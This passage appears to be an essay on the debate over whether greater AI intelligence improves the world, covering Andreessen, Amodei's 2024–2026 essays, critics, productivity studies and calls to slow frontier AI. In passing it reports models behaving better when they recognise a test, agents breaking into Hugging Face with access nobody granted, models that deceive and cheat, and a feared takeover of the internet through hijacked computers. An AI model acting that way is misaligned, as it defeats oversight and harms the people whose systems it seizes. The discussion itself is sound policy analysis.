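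Anthropic bases its claim about alignment on its own tests, and a capable model may sometimes recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Even if the claim is correct, better conduct reduces the expected damage only if the failure rate falls faster than the damage per failure rises. Developers can influence both by training the model and limiting what it can access. The calculation also omits the value of the newer model's work on the other 99,999 tasks, which could easily exceed a dollar per task.

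## The dispute over what more intelligence achieves in the world, 2023–2026

People who defend the premise expect AI's benefits to far outweigh its harms. The American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen stated the premise in very broad terms in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. He called intelligence "the ultimate engine of progress" and wrote that it "makes everything better". Fortune (2023) quotes his hope for "an intelligence takeoff that will expand our capabilities to unimagined heights". He also argued that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

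A year later, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a more careful version of the argument in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He guesses that it could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious disease and eliminating most cancer. Unlike Andreessen, he limits his prediction to a world in which "everything goes right".

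### The record of past gains

Their best argument comes from history. Amodei points out that life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 during the twentieth century, and that deaths from heart disease have fallen by more than half. The World Bank estimates that the share of the world's people living in extreme poverty fell from more than a third in 1990 to less than a tenth in 2019. People achieved much of this progress by finding out how diseases, crops and machines work, so a large increase in the ability to find things out should bring more of it.

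This is good evidence about knowledge, but knowledge was rarely enough on its own. Edward Jenner tested a smallpox vaccine in 1796, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. For most of the 181 years in between, people knew how to prevent the disease, but it kept killing. A World Health Organization campaign supported by the United States and the Soviet Union finally ended it. According to Ken Alibek, a senior scientist who defected in 1992, the Soviet Union was also producing smallpox as a weapon. Both projects used the same science, and governments decided which to carry through.

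Some of Amodei's forecasts also go beyond the trends he bases them on. He says cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 per cent a year. At that rate they would fall by 64 per cent in 50 years and 87 per cent in 100, but he thinks a reduction of 95 per cent or more is possible. He calls a lifespan of 150 "on trend" because life expectancy nearly doubled in the last century. As he acknowledges, that increase came mostly from preventing childhood deaths, and countries where few children now die can't repeat it.

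### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei's most useful idea is to ask how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and how soon. He borrows the notion of marginal returns from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and a laboratory may likewise gain little from more intelligence if it is short of something else. He lists five things that could run short:

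- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- **Predictability.** In a chaotic system, even a very powerful AI could see only slightly further ahead than today's computers.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, clinical trials and people's habits all slow change down.
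- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and "Pudding does not unstir."

The importance of the first limit depends on the share *f* of a project that consists of waiting that no amount of thinking can shorten. If AI does the rest *s* times faster, the project takes *f* + (1 − *f*)/*s* of its original time. A ten-year drug project with six years of experiments and four of thinking would take 6.4 years if AI did the thinking ten times faster, and could never take less than six. A century of work could fit into a decade only if unavoidable waiting made up no more than a tenth of it.

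Amodei answers that many discoveries don't depend on one another, so laboratories can pursue them at the same time. He also expects AI to find ways around some of the limits, for instance by inventing a cell experiment that replaces an animal test. He still thinks a hundredfold speed-up is very unlikely.

He argues that biology is short of insight because the same few people often make several major discoveries, and because some discoveries could have come much sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. This example looks stronger in hindsight, because nobody knows how many other bacterial curiosities would have led nowhere. Repeated success may also be partly due to better funding.

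The human constraints on Amodei's list assume that the AI is aligned, meaning that it has the goals its developers intend. He says an aligned AI would not want to get around people by breaking laws or harming them, and he leaves unaligned AI to discussions of risk. He is therefore estimating how much good a system with good goals could do. If a system had bad goals, slow experiments and missing data would protect people, because they would delay a weapon as well as a cure.

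### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Tim Crane, a philosopher of mind at Central European University, doubts that "more intelligence" means anything definite. In an interview by Arnold (2026), *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, he argues that "intelligent" is an evaluative word, like "moral" or "rational". It describes how well someone thinks, and there is no hidden quantity behind it for scientists to discover and engineers to copy. A person who is bad at logic may understand other people very well. IQ tests cover a limited range of abilities, and Crane calls restricting the word to those "a narrow stipulation". He concludes that no single scale could rank people, animals and machines, and therefore that there is no such thing as superintelligence.

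The last step goes too far. Athletic ability has no single scale either, because sprinting and weightlifting suit different bodies, but an athlete who beat everyone at every event would come top on any reasonable scale. Amodei defines powerful AI in roughly this way, by a list of things it does better than the best people. Crane is more persuasive against anyone who sees a model improve at mathematics and expects its judgement about people to improve too. His account may also help explain why the premise sounds obvious, because if "intelligent" is a word of praise, it is natural to assume that more intelligence is better.

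The AI researcher François Chollet treats intelligence as a quantity with a maximum. Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's newsletter, quotes him comparing it to the roundness of a ball, which engineers can improve very little once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere. Nobody knows how close people are to such a limit. Even a system no closer to it than a clever person could think much faster and work in a million copies, and Amodei's forecast relies heavily on both.

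David Krakauer, who studies complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, argued in Nautilus in 2026 that the capacity for stupidity grows with intelligence. He defines intelligence as making a hard problem easier and stupidity as making an easy problem harder. He distinguishes stupidity from ignorance, which is not knowing the answer. Building an ingenious hundred-page argument for the wrong answer is stupid in his sense, and only a clever person could do it. His examples include Project Cybersyn, which tried to manage Chile's economy in the early 1970s with cybernetic models and a network of telex machines. Krakauer thinks officials could often have achieved more in an afternoon by changing a price or asking people what they needed.

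This objection differs from the orthogonality thesis because Krakauer's clever people fail by their own standards. It shows that more reasoning power doesn't always make an agent more capable, as when some models got worse at counting fruit after reasoning for longer. The objection is still compatible with the claim that a more capable agent gets more of what it wants, since someone who makes easy problems hard is not very capable in that sense.

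Krakauer calls the relationship "close to a law of nature", but he supports it with examples rather than measurements. Intelligence also helps people catch mistakes, so a greater capacity for stupidity needn't lead to more stupidity. Cybersyn is a doubtful example because the government used its telex network to keep supplies moving during a 1972 strike, and the 1973 military coup ended the project before anyone could properly test the rest.

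### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think AI may change the world as much as electricity did, but over decades. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes inventing a method, building products with it, and the slower process of changing how organisations work. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Similarly, a hospital with a perfect diagnostic model would still have to train its staff, connect the model to its records and settle who is liable for mistakes.

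Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. A model might plan a company's finances very well, but it has no power over them until someone gives it access to the accounts. They therefore put more trust in monitoring, limits on access and other ordinary controls than in attempts to give a superintelligence good goals. They think a sudden jump in capability would do less harm than many people fear and less good than Amodei hopes.

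This helpfully corrects arguments that treat intelligence as if it acted on the world directly. But it assumes that people decide how much power a system gets, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 obtained access that nobody had given them. Adoption isn't always slow, either. Amodei says in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

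### From code to software that people use

Programming is a good place to measure what capability achieves, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. In July 2026, a study by He and colleagues reported that pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes into a shared program, were at 2.09 times their baseline.

Comparing the number of pull requests with a baseline measures how much more programmers proposed, but not whether the changes were worth making. Someone who used to submit one large change may now submit two small ones, and colleagues still have to review both. The comparison also attributes the whole increase to AI unless the baseline accounts for what the same people would have done without it. Some may have started using AI just as a busy project began.

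The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) compared AI's effects at several stages, from writing software to using it. Coding activity rose by as much as 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. If both figures applied to the same programmers, each release took more than twice as much coding as before.

Amodei's idea of marginal returns would predict this if programmers are now short of something other than code, such as good ideas, testing or users. Another possible explanation is that much of the extra code was not worth writing.

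Download counts don't show which of these explanations is right, because they are only a proxy for usefulness. They exclude programs that companies write for their own use. If a better app replaces a worse one, users benefit even though total downloads stay the same. People may also take years to adopt new products, as they did with the electric motor. The results do show that a large increase in an intermediate output can lead to a much smaller increase in later outputs, so a count of pull requests is poor evidence that people's lives have improved.

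### When most people mean well

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argues that wider capability could be disastrous even if technology always does what its users want. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no known way to put one back. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

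Nuclear weapons need materials that are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world in which people could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. If only one in a million of 5 billion adults wanted to destroy a city, that would be 5,000 people. Making the public ten times less violent would still leave 500, enough to ruin most countries.

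Some black balls could cause a catastrophe without anyone intending harm. If the climate were far more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is, billions of people could have caused one by heating their homes and driving to work. Each would gain a little from doing so and make almost no difference to the result, like the fishing crews with sonar.

Bostrom leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball. He argues that if it does, only much stronger policing and global governance would save us, and he recognises that such powers could support a tyranny. The hypothesis is less worrying if new capabilities help defenders as much as attackers. A tool for designing viruses might also design vaccines, but people would have to make and distribute the vaccine after the virus had begun to spread.

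### Amodei's call to slow down

During 2026 Amodei became more worried about whether people could handle such power. In a January essay quoted by Quartz, he wrote that it was unclear whether society had "the maturity to wield it". In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank.

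On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons:

1. AI is increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, so progress has become much faster since about the summer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had already warned that a system able to build its own successors could bring enormous good but might also make it harder for people to keep control.
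2. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did little economic damage, but he thinks more capable agents with similarly bad goals could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study these problems directly. He believes an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on standards and limits, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states where possible. Anthropic committed to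 the first of these steps.

On 30 November, Amodei set out principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), the principles include giving the government authority to block unsafe models, and perhaps making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Parekh reports in *AI* (2026) that Anthropic itself has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

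These essays abandon Andreessen's version of the premise, that intelligence makes everything better. If it did, more capable agents with the same faults would not have been more dangerous at Hugging Face. But Amodei never fully held that view, since even in 2024 he was describing what would happen if everything went right. He still expects AI to cure most major diseases, and he calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". But he now thinks greater capability will lead to better outcomes only if work on alignment and safeguards keeps up with it, and that at the present pace it may not.

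### Replies from those who oppose slowing

Andreessen's claim that people will die if AI is delayed is a serious objection to slowing down. Suppose, for illustration, that AI would prevent 20 million deaths a year, and slowing down postpones this by one year. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, the delay saves lives on average as long as it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.25 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill 80 million, the delay has to lower the probability by more than 25 points. People who agree about AI's benefits can therefore disagree about slowing down because they disagree about how bad the worst outcome is, or how much safety researchers could do with the extra time.

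Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, instead advised AI companies to "run as fast as you can," as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Antena 3's *Război între Anthropic și Nvidia pe tema AI* adds that he saw no need for new regulation and told companies just to hold products back until they were sure the products were safe. This would protect customers, but it wouldn't prevent harm that happens while a developer is still testing a product, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test at the time.

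Others doubt that a slowdown is possible. Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026) quotes the investment analyst Gene Munster, who expected companies to go from 200 miles an hour to 195 because each fears that its rivals will keep going. President Trump called fears of catastrophe a "hoax" and said that slowing down would help China. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that China's *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold China back. The rivalry is a good reason to doubt that one company or country can slow the field alone, but it doesn't show that racing is safe, because choices that are sensible for each competitor can still leave all of them worse off.

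Many critics questioned Amodei's motives. The investor Michael Burry, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*, called the proposal self-serving because slowing down benefits the companies already in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and argues that the industry should not regulate itself. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason for someone else to write the rules, but it is little evidence either way of whether the danger is real. Nvidia, which sells chips to AI companies, has a commercial interest in faster AI development.

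David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, complained more specifically that Anthropic's lobbyists want the legislation to cover any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations (OhmyNews, *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*). The leading models use about a hundred times as many, so he says a startup that adapts a much smaller open model could face the same burden as Anthropic. If he has described the lobbying correctly, legislators could answer this objection by raising the threshold, but any fixed threshold may miss smaller models that become dangerous as training methods improve.

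Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that by early December the proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Some critics thought they were too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wanted to ban AI too powerful for people to control. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to Amodei's claim that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz said that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and has to believe it because nothing else could justify Anthropic's strategy of building the technology itself.
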